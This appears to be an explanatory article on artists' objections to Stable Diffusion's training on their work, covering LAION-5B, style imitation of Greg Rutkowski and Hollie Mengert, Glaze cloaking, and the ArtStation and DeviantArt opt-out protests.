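# Artists' protests against Stable Diffusion and the movement to opt out of AI training

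## How Stable Diffusion learned from artists' work

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model that generates pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. Stability AI, a startup in London, released it as a free download on August 22, 2022. Its developers had trained it on images from the web, including many paintings, illustrations and photographs, without asking the people who made them. Artists began to object within weeks. Users were typing painters' names into prompts to get pictures in their styles, and they used the name of the Polish fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski far more often than Picasso's. By the end of the year, illustrators were protesting on ArtStation, a site where they show their portfolios, and campaigners were building tools for artists to opt out of having their work used for training. How much these efforts could change depended a good deal on how the developers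 had built and released the model.

### A model anyone could keep

Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of the CompVis group, by then at LMU Munich, led the work on Stable Diffusion, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. They started from a method that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues had published in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). The German nonprofit LAION supplied the list of training images, and Stability AI supplied the computers. ActuIA reported that Stability AI announced on August 10 that it would release the model first to about 1,000 researchers.

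The terms for researchers forbade them to share the model. Esser's *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* replaced those terms for the public version. The new license allowed commercial use and let anyone distribute copies as long as they included the license. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the model was a single file of "a few gigabytes" and needed about 7 GB of graphics memory, which many gaming computers had.

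This made it unlike DALL-E 2, the rival generator that OpenAI ran on its own servers. OpenAI could block a word or swap the model for every user. Stability AI could publish a better Stable Diffusion but could not recall the old ones, so any concession that artists won from it after August 2022 could bind only later models. The download page for CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* still showed 69,003 downloads in one month in mid-2026, and *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) describes version 1.5 as the most popular choice on Civitai, a large site for sharing image models.

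### A list of links

The training images came from LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion image links with captions. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B* that they started with Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of some three billion web pages about once a month, and picked out the images that had alt text. Alt text is a short description in a page's code, which screen readers read aloud for people who cannot see the picture and search engines use for indexing.

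That gave the team around 50 billion candidates. They downloaded the images, removed very small files and captions of fewer than five characters, and used the CLIP model to score how well each remaining caption matched its image. They then removed English pairs scoring below 0.28 and pairs in other languages scoring below 0.26. The process eliminated about nine in ten candidates. Afterwards the team deleted the images. LAION's *Questions, answered* describes its datasets as indexes to the internet, containing addresses and alt texts but no image files.

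Nobody looked through the resulting dataset. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp calculated that one full-time employee would need 781 years to do so at one second per image. They also found that about 937 million pairs had scored within 0.01 of the cutoff, so a slightly stricter cutoff would have removed them all. This system favored pictures with careful captions. Shop owners write alt text to rank on Google, and Pinterest users learned to write it because the site builds its captions from it. Artists who carefully described their paintings for blind visitors were also unknowingly labeling them for a training set.

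One row in *improved aesthetics 6.5plus*, an extract of the list's images with the highest predicted beauty scores, has the caption "Aspens Painting - Aspen Flame by Erin Hanson". Hanson is a living painter. The picture may have been on a portfolio page, with that caption as its alt text. Common Crawl archived the page, and LAION's software found the image there. CLIP scored the match between caption and picture at 0.346, well above the cutoff. The row also records the image's size (236 by 313 pixels), an estimated 4% chance that it has a watermark, and a predicted beauty score of 6.6.

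### From the list to the model

A developer who wants to train on LAION-5B has to choose a part of it and download the pictures from their original addresses. Stable Diffusion's developers took the 2.3 billion pairs with English captions. According to the CompVis card, they trained for 237,000 steps on small versions of these images, then for 194,000 steps on a set of high-resolution ones. For version 1.2 they added 515,000 steps on a narrower selection of images with at least 512 pixels on each side, a predicted beauty score above 5 and an estimated watermark probability below one half. None of these filters was based on permission. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the post that announced the list, had stated that "the images are under their copyright" and recommended against using the data for finished products.

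This copy of "Aspen Flame" meets the beauty and watermark criteria for the version 1.2 selection but is too small to be included. It qualified for the first stage of training, but may not have been used there either. That stage ran for 237,000 steps at a stated 2,048 images per step, which comes to about 485 million images, roughly a fifth of the English list. Finding a picture in LAION-5B shows that the developers could have trained on it, but is not enough to establish whether they did.

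The training itself is a guessing exercise. Software first compresses each image; a picture of 512 by 512 pixels shrinks to a grid of 64 by 64, with about one forty-eighth as many numbers. It then mixes random noise into the grid, and the model has to estimate what noise went in, with the caption as a clue. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues, slightly simplified, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

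$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here ε is the noise the software added, z_t is the noisy grid at noise level t, y is the caption, and τ(y) is the caption turned into numbers. The model's estimate of the noise is ε_θ, where θ is the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the file people download. After each batch, the software adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next estimates closer to the actual noise. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and gradually removes the estimated noise, using the user's prompt in place of the caption.

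### How a name becomes a style

The text encoder, τ in the formula, turns words into numbers. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (Radford et al., 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Training makes their outputs more similar for a picture and its own caption, and less similar for every mismatched pair in the batch. As a result, a name that often appears beside a certain kind of picture ends up with numbers close to the numbers for that kind of picture.

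Stable Diffusion's developers kept this encoder fixed and trained the image model to use its output. The encoder turns a prompt into a sequence of vectors, each with 768 numbers. At many points in the image model, the words most relevant to each region of the emerging picture influence that region most. If "Erin Hanson" appears often in captions, the model can predict the noise better by linking her name to whatever her paintings have in common, such as palette or brushwork. A later prompt for "a mountain lake by Erin Hanson" uses the same link, even if she never painted such a scene.

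In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images a model needs before it can imitate an art style. Testing this directly would have meant repeatedly retraining a model with more pictures by one artist, which they estimated would cost about $10 million. Instead, they took two sets of 400 art styles, generated 1,000 images for each style, and measured how closely these resembled the training images. In Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, resemblance jumped at about 112 training images for classical styles and 198 for modern ones. In version 2.1, it jumped at about 185 and 241. These figures are rough because the method assumes that a model learns equally from every image, and only one art expert checked the style scores, on 20 styles. That expert's ratings did agree with the thresholds 95% of the time.

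Verma and colleagues suspect that the later version needed more pictures because it uses a different text encoder, OpenCLIP. OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so most public replications are trained on LAION's lists instead, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes. An artist's name can therefore affect the output more in one version than in another without the artist doing anything.

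### Which sites the pictures came from

Artists could not easily check any of this in August 2022, because the lists came as huge files in obscure formats. In *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images...*, the writer and technologist Andy Baio (2022) describes putting about 12 million of the images in a searchable database with the programmer Simon Willison. This was about 2% of the 600 million images used to train the model's three latest versions at that time. Willison's *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* gives the exact count as 12,096,835 rows.

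Nearly half of the images, 47%, came from just 100 web domains. Some of the hosts in Baio's count:

| Host | Images in the sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | over 1 million | 8.5% |
| WordPress-hosted blogs | 819,000 | 6.8% |
| Fine Art America (prints and posters) | 698,000 | 5.8% |
| 123RF (stock images) | 497,000 | 4.1% |
| DeviantArt (art community) | 67,000 | 0.6% |
| ArtStation | 6,292 | 0.05% |

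The ArtStation figure is surprisingly low for the site that became the center of the protests, but another 2,740 images with "artstation" in their captions were hosted on other sites, including Pinterest. Other people repost artists' work, and the copies are collected along with the originals or instead of them. Taking down a portfolio would have left those copies online.

Baio also searched the captions for more than 1,800 artists. Thomas Kinkade, the American painter of glowing cottages, had the most images, with 9,268. Only three of the 25 most frequent names belonged to living artists: Phil Koch, Steve Henderson and Erin Hanson, who painted "Aspen Flame". Rutkowski had 15 images. These counts cover only the extract, which is limited to images with a predicted beauty score of 6 or more, about 0.5% of the pictures in the first round of training. A caption search also misses works whose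 captions omit the artist's name. It can overcount too, since Verma and colleagues found that only about 60% of images whose captions mention a person or style actually contain that person or style.

### Why deletion does not reach the model

If LAION removed "Aspen Flame" from its list now, the trained model would not change. Developers who download the new list would no longer get the link, but older copies would keep it, and LAION says it cannot act on past releases that circulate by torrent.

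The model file is a few gigabytes and was trained on 2.3 billion images, which leaves a byte or two per image, so it cannot hold a separate copy of each one that someone could take out. Each image slightly adjusted weights that all the other images also adjusted, and nobody recorded which adjustments came from which image. The CompVis model card does report "some degree of memorization" of images that appear many times in the data. Ordinarily, the sure way to remove a painting is to train the model again without it, and the first training took 150,000 hours of processor time. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (Ghosh and Fossas, 2022) called on developers to provide tools for "unlearning" a work when its owner withdraws consent. Such a tool would not affect copies of the model already on people's computers.

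In December 2023, a Stanford researcher reported that some of the links in LAION-5B led to illegal content. LAION withdrew the list and later issued a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, but models trained on the old list stayed in use.

### Adding an artist afterwards

A style can also get into the model after release through fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of images. According to *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), one method, DreamBooth, needs only three to five pictures of a subject and ties them to a made-up word that the user can then put in prompts. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning a model on an artist's style can take as few as 20 works and under 20 minutes on a cheap home graphics card. In the first well-known case, a Reddit user trained a model on the style of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and posted it for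 anyone to use.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, further reduced the computing resources this required. The trainer keeps the model's large tables of weights fixed and learns a small correction for each, stored as two thin tables that are multiplied together. For a 768-by-768 table, which has 589,824 numbers, a correction built from two 768-by-4 tables has only 6,144. Users share these corrections as small add-on files and load them into their own copies of the model. Civitai users were training 868,069 add-ons a month, according to a case study by the cloud company Runpod cited in *Customization under Fire* (2026). This is a vendor's figure and includes add-ons of every kind, not just those for artists' styles.

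The thresholds that Verma and colleagues measured apply only to Stable Diffusion's original training. Someone who downloads the model can fine-tune it on 20 of a painter's pictures and then imitate that painter, even if the painter's work never appeared in LAION-5B.

### Three complaints

People often run the artists' objections together. They are worth separating, because a remedy for one can leave the others where they were.

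The complaint about consent concerns the training itself, and it would apply even if the model never produced anything resembling the artist's work. Baio found it absurd to compare the training to a student learning by looking at paintings, as its defenders do, because the system can produce thousands of images a minute. LAION can answer that European and German law allow data mining for research. That defense is weaker for a company that sells access to the finished model, as Stability AI did through its DreamStudio service. Artists began suing over the training in January 2023. In a survey by Shan and colleagues, which drew 1,207 responses, nearly all from artists, the taking of work without permission or payment was a major concern in itself. One respondent would have had "no problem" with the technology if developers had asked artists and paid them.

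Style imitation depends on what users ask for, and fine-tuning makes it possible even when an artist's work is not in the original dataset. Artists have always learned by copying one another, and Ghosh and Fossas accept that this has its place when people do it ethically. The ease of imitation and the use of living artists' names were new. NightCafe, a commercial service that added Stable Diffusion, was recommending such names to its paying customers within days of the release. An opt-out from training would reduce imitation by name in future models, but it could not stop someone from fine-tuning a model on 20 downloaded pictures.

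Consent would not resolve the complaint about competition, because a model trained entirely on licensed or public-domain pictures could still take commissions from illustrators and crowd their work out of search results. Ghosh and Fossas point out that painters once had similar fears about photography, and that painting and photography now coexist. The artists surveyed by Shan and colleagues were less hopeful. Of these artists, 97% expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security, and 24% thought AI art had already affected their own. They had heard of the survey through professional networks where the subject was already sensitive, and their answers are impressions unsupported by records of lost income.

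## Greg Rutkowski's name in prompts and the dispute over style

Greg Rutkowski paints dragons, wizards and castles in a style that draws on classical painting. He has worked on Dungeons & Dragons, Magic: The Gathering and video games such as Horizon Forbidden West. In September 2022, less than a month after Stable Diffusion's release, MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022) reported that his name had come up about 93,000 times on Lexica, a website that collects Stable Diffusion images and their prompts. The names of Picasso, Leonardo da Vinci and Michelangelo had each come up around 2,000 times or fewer.

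### What the counts measure

Rutkowski's name appeared with a little under 1% of the more than 10 million images and prompts on Lexica. The figure of 93,000 seems to be a count of pictures, since The Hustle's *AI can't get enough of this fantasy artist* compared it with the 16,800 images returned by a search for "cat". One prompt usually produces several pictures. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano and colleagues, 2024) reports that DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion prompts from 2022, has 14 million images for 1.8 million distinct prompts. At that ratio, 93,000 pictures would come from about 12,000 prompts. The count also leaves out people who ran the model at home and posted nothing. Both problems affect the count for Picasso's name too, so they do little to reduce Rutkowski's lead.

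The count also doesn't show how many of the pictures looked like his. In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of images from the same prompt, with and without an artist's name, and scored how similar the two were. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average similarity was 0.52 for short prompts and 0.64 for longer, more realistic ones, so the name made less difference in long prompts. Prompts in 2022 were often long strings of stock phrases such as "highly detailed" and "trending on artstation", which early guides recommended to improve the pictures.

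A larger figure also circulates, which comes from BBC's *AI*. In that article, Rutkowski said that people had used his name in AI art tools in general more than 400,000 times since September 2022, but the article names no index or method. His figure is plausible, since *Stylebreeder* (2024) found his name 521,464 times in prompts from a single site, Artbreeder. But his figure and the Lexica count cover different tools, so comparing them cannot show how fast the use of his name grew.

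Other counts vary widely. *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* (2023), a study of Stable Diffusion in art education, gives the highest share. *Civiverse* (2024) covers later prompts for open models, and Kapwing's *The Most-Used Prompts For AI Videos and Images* covers Midjourney, a rival generator that people use through the chat service Discord.

| Source | What it counted | Rutkowski's name |
|---|---|---|
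| *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* | 72,980 Stable Diffusion prompts | 41.06% |
| McCormack and colleagues | DiffusionDB prompts that name anyone | 9.58%, most frequent |
| *Stylebreeder* | Artbreeder prompts | 521,464 times, third among artists |
| *Civiverse* | Prompts from September 2023 to April 2024 | roughly 0.5% to 1.1% |
| Kapwing | Midjourney prompts, as of August 2025 | 134,695, second among illustrators |

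The 41% comes from a small sample and is a poor guide to how often people used Rutkowski's name in general. The 9.58% is a share of only the prompts that mention a person, but it is still nearly seven times the share of the next artist, James Jean. Rutkowski's name is missing from the top ten in McCormack and colleagues' Midjourney samples from both 2022 and 2023, so its absence in 2023 does not show a decline. The habit of typing "Greg Rutkowski" seems to have started mainly among Stable Diffusion users.

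### Why his name spread

Rutkowski is prolific, and many good-quality images of his work were online. MIT Technology Review reported that he had also added alt text in English when he uploaded them, which gave the training software usable captions. Disco Diffusion, an earlier image generator, had offered his name as an example prompt, so some users were already using it in prompts before Stable Diffusion existed. Rutkowski told Creative Bloq in *It's terrifying* that some generators later made his name a "default prompt" that people could click.

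The alt text is probably only part of the explanation. Baio found just 15 captions mentioning Rutkowski in his small extract of Stable Diffusion's training data. The association may also come from CLIP, whose training data OpenAI never released. If that data contained many captioned Rutkowski paintings, the encoder would have linked his name to painterly fantasy scenes before Stable Diffusion's training began.

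### Pictures he had not made

Rutkowski at first thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name to see whether a client had published one of his pieces, and found work under his name that he had not made. "It's been just a month. What about in a year?" he asked. According to Creative Bloq, people even signed his name to generated pictures, which confused fans and others in the industry. *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* describes how generated pictures with artists' names in their prompts push the originals down in search results.

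Rutkowski did not blame the people typing his name, for whom it was "a cool experiment". He complained in Hyperallergic's *He's Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* that the generators used artists' names and works without permission. Confusion over authorship had already affected him, and he also feared for his career. One of his illustrations takes 20 to 40 hours, while a generator needs seconds. He expected to lose income but did not mention a lost commission in these interviews. He told Creative Bloq that he was busy with new projects and lucky to work for Dungeons & Dragons and Magic, whose art directors "appreciate a human hand".

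### "What did you do to greg"

On November 24, 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, and users found that putting Greg Rutkowski's name in a prompt no longer produced pictures much like his. "What did you do to greg," one asked on Discord, as quoted in The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022). Many assumed that the company had deleted his work. Creative Bloq reported that Stability AI had removed the model's ability to imitate specific artists. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, the company had kept famous modern artists' pictures but removed their names from the labels.

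Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, told The Verge that "there has been no specific filtering of artists here" and confirmed that their images were still in the training data. He attributed the change to the switch from CLIP to LAION's OpenCLIP. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

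Mostaque's account fits the evidence best. A new encoder would weaken the effect of many artists' names at once, as users observed. Baio's search showed that LAION's captions contained artists' names, and The Algorithmic Bridge offers no evidence that anybody removed them. But Mostaque had an interest in the matter, and he did not answer when The Verge asked whether the company was trying to avoid lawsuits. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology*, considered it reasonable to assume that it was. The company may have wanted an encoder with known training data and also welcomed the weaker effect of artists' names.

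Changing the encoder made Rutkowski's paintings harder to call up by name, but it was not the concession on consent that deleting them would have been. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022) supposed that he would be pleased, but he later told Creative Bloq that "an AI never forgets" and that Stability AI should rebuild its commercial datasets from scratch without artists' work.

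Older versions of Stable Diffusion were still on people's computers, and Mostaque said that users who wanted the artists back could fine-tune the model to restore them. In 2023 users shared a LoRA that restored Rutkowski's style. A later LoRA, *GregRutkowskiStyle* on Hugging Face, was trained on 111 images and has no trigger word, so users can apply the style by loading the file, without typing his name.

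### Thirty-two illustrations

Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, never had Rutkowski's fame as a prompt, but in the autumn of 2022 a Reddit user copied her style by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations. Users could then get images in that style by including "holliemengert artstyle" in a prompt. The Reddit user was Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian engineering student in Canada who hoped to make comic books. The training took about two and a half hours on a rented processor and cost him less than $2. Andy Baio interviewed both Mengert and Kalu for *Invasive Diffusion* (Baio, 2022).

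Mengert called it "invasive" and said she would have refused if he had asked. She could not have given permission for some of the pictures anyway, because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned them. She was also unimpressed by the copies, saying the model could reproduce her brush textures and some colors but did poorly at the relatable characters that get an illustrator hired. Having her name on the tool bothered her most.

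Kalu believed that the training was legal, nobody can copyright a style, and the technology was coming regardless. On Reddit he had argued that fine-tuning on one artist was no worse than using Stable Diffusion, since both contributed to "the destruction of the current industry". When Baio asked whether artists should have any say, he hesitated, and admitted that this case "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". He had kept her name in the model to avoid hiding her influence, but after hearing that she was unhappy, he renamed it Illustration-Diffusion and added a note that she was not affiliated with it. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 images by the comic book artist James Daly III.

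The new name met her main objection, but the model could still imitate her exactly as before.

### Can a style belong to someone?

There is a good case for treating styles as common property. Kapwing quotes Kwame Anthony Appiah, the ethics columnist of the New York Times Magazine, who describes the history of art as people borrowing from earlier work. He points out that copyright protects a particular image but leaves others free to use the ideas behind it. Rutkowski's own paintings draw on old masters and earlier fantasy artists. If illustrators could own styles, he might need permission from some of those artists, and students who learn by imitation would have an even harder time.

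Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, also quoted by Kapwing, reply that some styles are so distinctive that they become almost part of a person's identity. They argue that imitating such a style under the artist's name can threaten the artist's livelihood and legacy. It is hard to say how distinctive a style must be to qualify. Rutkowski thought his name had caught on because it was "just delivering cool results", which suggests that many users wanted a polished fantasy picture and did not much care whose style it was.

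The cartoonist Sarah Andersen argues against the comparison with human learning in an essay on the AI Incident Database, saying that people who copy her cannot help bringing something of themselves to the drawing. That is often true, but some forgers are very good, and Mengert saw plenty missing from the machine's version of her work. Baio's point about speed is stronger. At 20 hours each, 93,000 paintings would take one person about 930 years of full-time work, while users of Stable Diffusion made that many pictures in under four weeks. Society could tolerate human imitators partly because they were slow, and no group of them could have buried an artist's portfolio in imitations within a month. This is a reason to protect artists from mass imitation, though it does not establish that anyone owns a style.

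Using Rutkowski's name in prompts raises a separate problem. Painters who have learned from him do not normally write "Greg Rutkowski" under every picture, but people who publish their prompts do, and a search engine may treat the name as a credit. This is close to misattribution, which is objectionable whoever owns the style. Websites could reduce it by hiding artists' names in published prompts.

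O'Reilly's *Beyond Imitation* also distinguishes between an artist's influence on training and a prompt that deliberately copies that artist. In its hypothetical example, Magic's publisher uses Rutkowski's name in prompts instead of hiring him, which the article argues would give him a clear claim to lost income. The article overstates the reach of copyright when it suggests that copying a style for profit would violate it. But it does identify the users who matter most to his livelihood, those who would otherwise hire him, since most people who generate dragons for fun would never have commissioned a painting.

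*What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* suggests a compromise in which commercial services pay artists according to how often their names appear in prompts, much as streaming services pay musicians. The paper concedes that this would miss works that influence an image without being named. The scheme would also pay nothing for a LoRA with no trigger word, and companies could avoid paying by disabling artists' names in prompts.

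Artists disagree about image generators. McCormack and colleagues note that Peter Mohrbacher and Ruan Jia, whose names were also among the most popular in prompts, have both described ways to use the tools in their own work. The researchers doubt that AI-generated pictures seriously threaten human art, because copying the surface of a style is not artistic innovation. Even if they are right, that may be little comfort to someone selling illustrations. In the survey by Shan and colleagues, 77% of artists judged sample imitations successful or very successful. Several could spot differences up close but doubted that the public would.

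### Glaze

Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago built Glaze for artists who want to keep posting their work but make it harder to imitate. The program adds a cloak to a picture, a set of small changes that people barely notice but that mislead a model during fine-tuning.

It first chooses a target style that is clearly different from the artist's own. Then it makes a copy of the picture in that style, for example a fantasy landscape redone as a Van Gogh, with the same subject and layout. Finally, it looks for a small change to the original that makes a model's image encoder produce nearly the same numbers for it as for the restyled copy:

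$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta| < p$$

Here x is the original picture, δ is the cloak, and Ω(x,T) is the copy in target style T. Φ is the encoder that turns an image into numbers, and p limits how visible the cloak may be. Because the original and the copy show the same scene, most of the change is in style. A model fine-tuned on several cloaked pictures then links the artist's name to a style closer to T. Cloaking one picture took about 1.2 minutes on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

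For the main test, four professional artists each supplied 26 to 34 private works, none of which were in the public training sets that the team checked. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 80% of each artist's pictures and asked other artists to judge the imitations. Without Glaze, they considered the artist's style safe in only 4.6% of ratings, which also shows that the new encoder had done little to protect against fine-tuning. With Glaze, the figure rose to 94.3%. It stayed above 85% when the team tried several ways of defeating the cloaks, and 92% of the artists surveyed found the changes small enough to accept.

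When only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked with Glaze, raters still judged the protection successful 87.2% of the time. But someone imitating Rutkowski could avoid cloaked work entirely by using only paintings he had posted before Glaze existed, and 20 would be enough. Later research found that imitators could also weaken or get around such cloaks, so the cloaks offer less lasting protection than the first tests suggested.

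### Studio Ghibli and the names that still work

In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) explained that it was part of the chatbot's own model, unlike the DALL-E models. Users soon filled social media with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. McDonald's Mexico posted some too, then removed them after a backlash. Kapwing quotes a critic who dismissed the images as pastiche, and a fan and AI developer who saw the craze as a "heartfelt celebration of the studio's work".

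OpenAI had designed its earlier DALL-E 3 to refuse requests for the style of a living artist. That rule would have blocked "Greg Rutkowski", but it is less clear how it applies to a studio such as Studio Ghibli, even though people associate its look with a living director, Hayao Miyazaki. OpenAI's more recent *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describe filters for prompts and finished images. The second breaks down its test results by type of harm, including sexual, violent and political images, but neither lists imitation of living artists as a category. OpenAI may still refuse such requests, but these documents give no figures for how reliably it does so.

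Artists' names now have much less effect in some open models. Su and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, another popular model, and found that an artist's name often changed little or nothing, even in a short prompt. They suspect that the developers filtered the training data, but caution that a user might still get the style by describing it. Midjourney has stopped encouraging users to try artists' names, according to Kapwing.

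Fine-tuning has since become easier. fal's *Krea 2 Style LoRAs*, a 2026 collection for a newer model, offers 1,503 style add-ons. Some were made from only about five images, whereas Kalu used 32. Some of the styles came from generated pictures, so the number of add-ons is not a count of artists copied.

Some art sites forbid uploads that people made by prompting with an artist's name, but moderators rarely see the prompt. Su and colleagues tested whether software could identify the named artist from the picture, using 1.95 million images and 110 artists. No method identified the artist more than 91% of the time. When the task was only to tell whether the prompt had named any artist, the best method was right 92.5% of the time for short prompts and 70.7% for realistic ones, where guessing would score 50%. They did not test pictures from fine-tuned models like the one based on Mengert's work,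 which people may prompt without naming an artist.

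## The ArtStation protest and the NoAI tag

In late 2022, the sites where artists show their work had to decide whether to accept AI-generated images and whether to let AI developers train on work that members had already uploaded. DeviantArt, which had more than 60 million registered members, was the first to announce its policies and had to change one almost immediately.

### DreamUp and the "noai" label

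In November 2022 DeviantArt launched DreamUp, an image generator built on Stable Diffusion. DeviantArt's *Create AI-Generated Art Fairly with DreamUp* promised that the company would not add members' pictures to DreamUp's or anyone else's training data. The promise covered only DeviantArt's own conduct, and Stable Diffusion had already been trained on pictures from the site.

Artists who wanted to keep their names out of prompts for DreamUp, DeviantArt's AI image generator, had to fill in a form, and Creative Bloq reported that the review took 10 days. To tell outside companies not to train on their work, they had to add a new "noai" label to each picture individually, and some members had thousands of works on the site. The illustrator Nicholas Kole called this "ABSURD" in a post quoted in Know Your Meme's *DeviantArt Users Irate As Site Introduces AI Art Generator 'DreamUp'*, and threatened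 to leave unless he could opt out his whole gallery. According to Artnet News' *DeviantArt's New A.I. Generator Angers Artists*, DeviantArt gave way in less than 12 hours, applying the label to every picture and letting members remove it.

Many members were still unhappy. An artist quoted by Dazed called the system "basically just a tag", and Plagiarism Today's *Lessons from DeviantArt’s AI Debacle* (2022) pointed out that it came too late to affect Stable Diffusion. DeviantArt's new terms of service required developers to leave labeled pictures out of their training data, but *Creatives Fight Back* found it unclear what would happen to a developer who didn't comply.

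### "No to AI generated images"

A month later Kole helped start a larger protest on ArtStation, which Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had bought in 2021. AI-generated pictures had begun appearing on the site's front page. On December 9 the artist Dan Eder complained about them in a post quoted by Game World Observer. He enjoyed using Midjourney and thought it useful for mood boards and references, but he found it "beyond disrespectful" to put the result of a prompt beside work that had taken hundreds of hours.

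The illustrator Alexander Nanitchkov had made a picture of a red "no" sign over the letters "AI", with the words "No to AI generated images" underneath. Kole explained in Vice's *Artists Are Revolting Against AI Art on ArtStation* (2022) that he saw the costume designer Imogen Chayes's post of it slipping down the page while a generated picture did well. He posted the same image to keep it trending and invited his Twitter followers to join in.

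From Tuesday, December 13, copies of an image protesting AI-generated pictures filled ArtStation's front page, the trending page that many prompts mentioned. The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation* (2022) put the number of participants in the hundreds, while 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images* put it in the thousands.

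Some protesters wanted ArtStation to ban generated images, and others would have accepted compulsory labels. Kole argued that the site's rules already excluded generated images, since members may publish only work that they own or have permission to use, and a generator draws on other people's labor. ArtStation disagreed, and on December 14 it published an FAQ confirming that members could use AI in the work they posted. It promised tags for artists who did not want developers to train AI on their work, but would not apply them by default. It explained that it did not want its own rules to hold back AI researchers and companies that respected copyright law and artists' choices.

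The replies were furious. Kotaku Australia reported that several prominent game and film artists had posted screenshots of themselves deleting their accounts. Kole called the response "inadequate and evasive".

Moderators had also removed many of the first protest images. Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* reports that artists posted more, some with the line "Round Two, You're Not Listening". On December 22 ArtStation announced that it was moderating posts that broke its terms of service, to keep the site usable. Carter (2022), in *ArtStation is hiding anti-AI artwork images on its platform*, thought it might be relying on a rule against spam and bulk messages. Thousands of copies of one picture fit that description, and they must have buried some ordinary portfolios. But ArtStation was removing protest images while leaving up the AI-generated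 images that had prompted them, so artists understandably thought it had taken a side.

### Who has to ask

ArtStation released the NoAI tag on December 16. Artists could apply it to a single project or, through an account setting, to all their past and future posts. ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) explained that artists who left it off were neither allowing nor forbidding training. Whether training was legal would depend on copyright law, which was unsettled.

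Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, defended this choice over the holidays. Carter quotes him as saying that locking AI out by default would turn Epic into a "You can't make AI" gatekeeper and prohibit uses that copyright law permits. Artists argued for the opposite default. "This should be on an opt-in basis only," wrote art_of_pilgrim in *Off By Default*, one of many protest posts. PC Gamer's *ArtStation will allow artists to opt out of AI programs* reported that Nanitchkov also wanted the tag on for everyone.

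Sweeney was right that tagging work by default would have made a choice for artists who had expressed no view. But any of them could have switched the tag off, as DeviantArt's members already could. A default tag would not have stopped developers who had an artist's agreement, so Epic's policy mostly protected those who did not want to ask for it.

ArtStation's *AI Filters* (2023) describes a filter the site also added in early 2023 to hide pictures labeled "CreatedWithAI". It worked only if uploaders labeled their generated pictures.

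### What the tag does

When an artist turns on NoAI, ArtStation adds an instruction to the hidden code of the web page. DeviantArt's *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets* gives its own version of the line:

`<meta name="robots" content="noai">`

The NoAI tag gives notice that an artist does not want their work used to train AI, but it does not block access to the work. ArtStation's terms of service forbid companies to train image generators on work with the tag.

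A program has to open a web page to find the NoAI tag in its code, and a program that collects training images may never do so. The pictures on a page are separate files with their own addresses. For example, in October 2026 the code of ArtStation's marketplace page for *Wood and Bark Maker for NOMAD SCULPT*, a set of textures for digital sculpting, included the instruction "NoAI, index", which allows search engines to list the page but tells AI developers not to use it. The preview picture has its own address on another server. A developer working from a list of links such as LAION-5B would request the picture directly and never receive the page.

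DeviantArt tried to close this gap by also sending "noai" in an HTTP header, which is information sent with the image file. img2dataset, a free program that downloads images from lists of links, skips pictures with this header unless the user adds one setting to turn the check off. The header can therefore protect a picture whose address is already on an old list. ArtStation's 2022 announcement mentions only the line in the page. Neither method covers copies that other people have posted elsewhere.

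Website owners can also use an older tool, robots.txt. This text file names crawlers, which are programs that automatically visit websites and download their content, and lists the parts of the site they should avoid. A crawler can read this file before it requests anything else, but it has to fetch a page or picture to find a "noai" instruction. Only cooperative crawlers comply with either one, as MDN's *X-Robots-Tag header* notes for headers.

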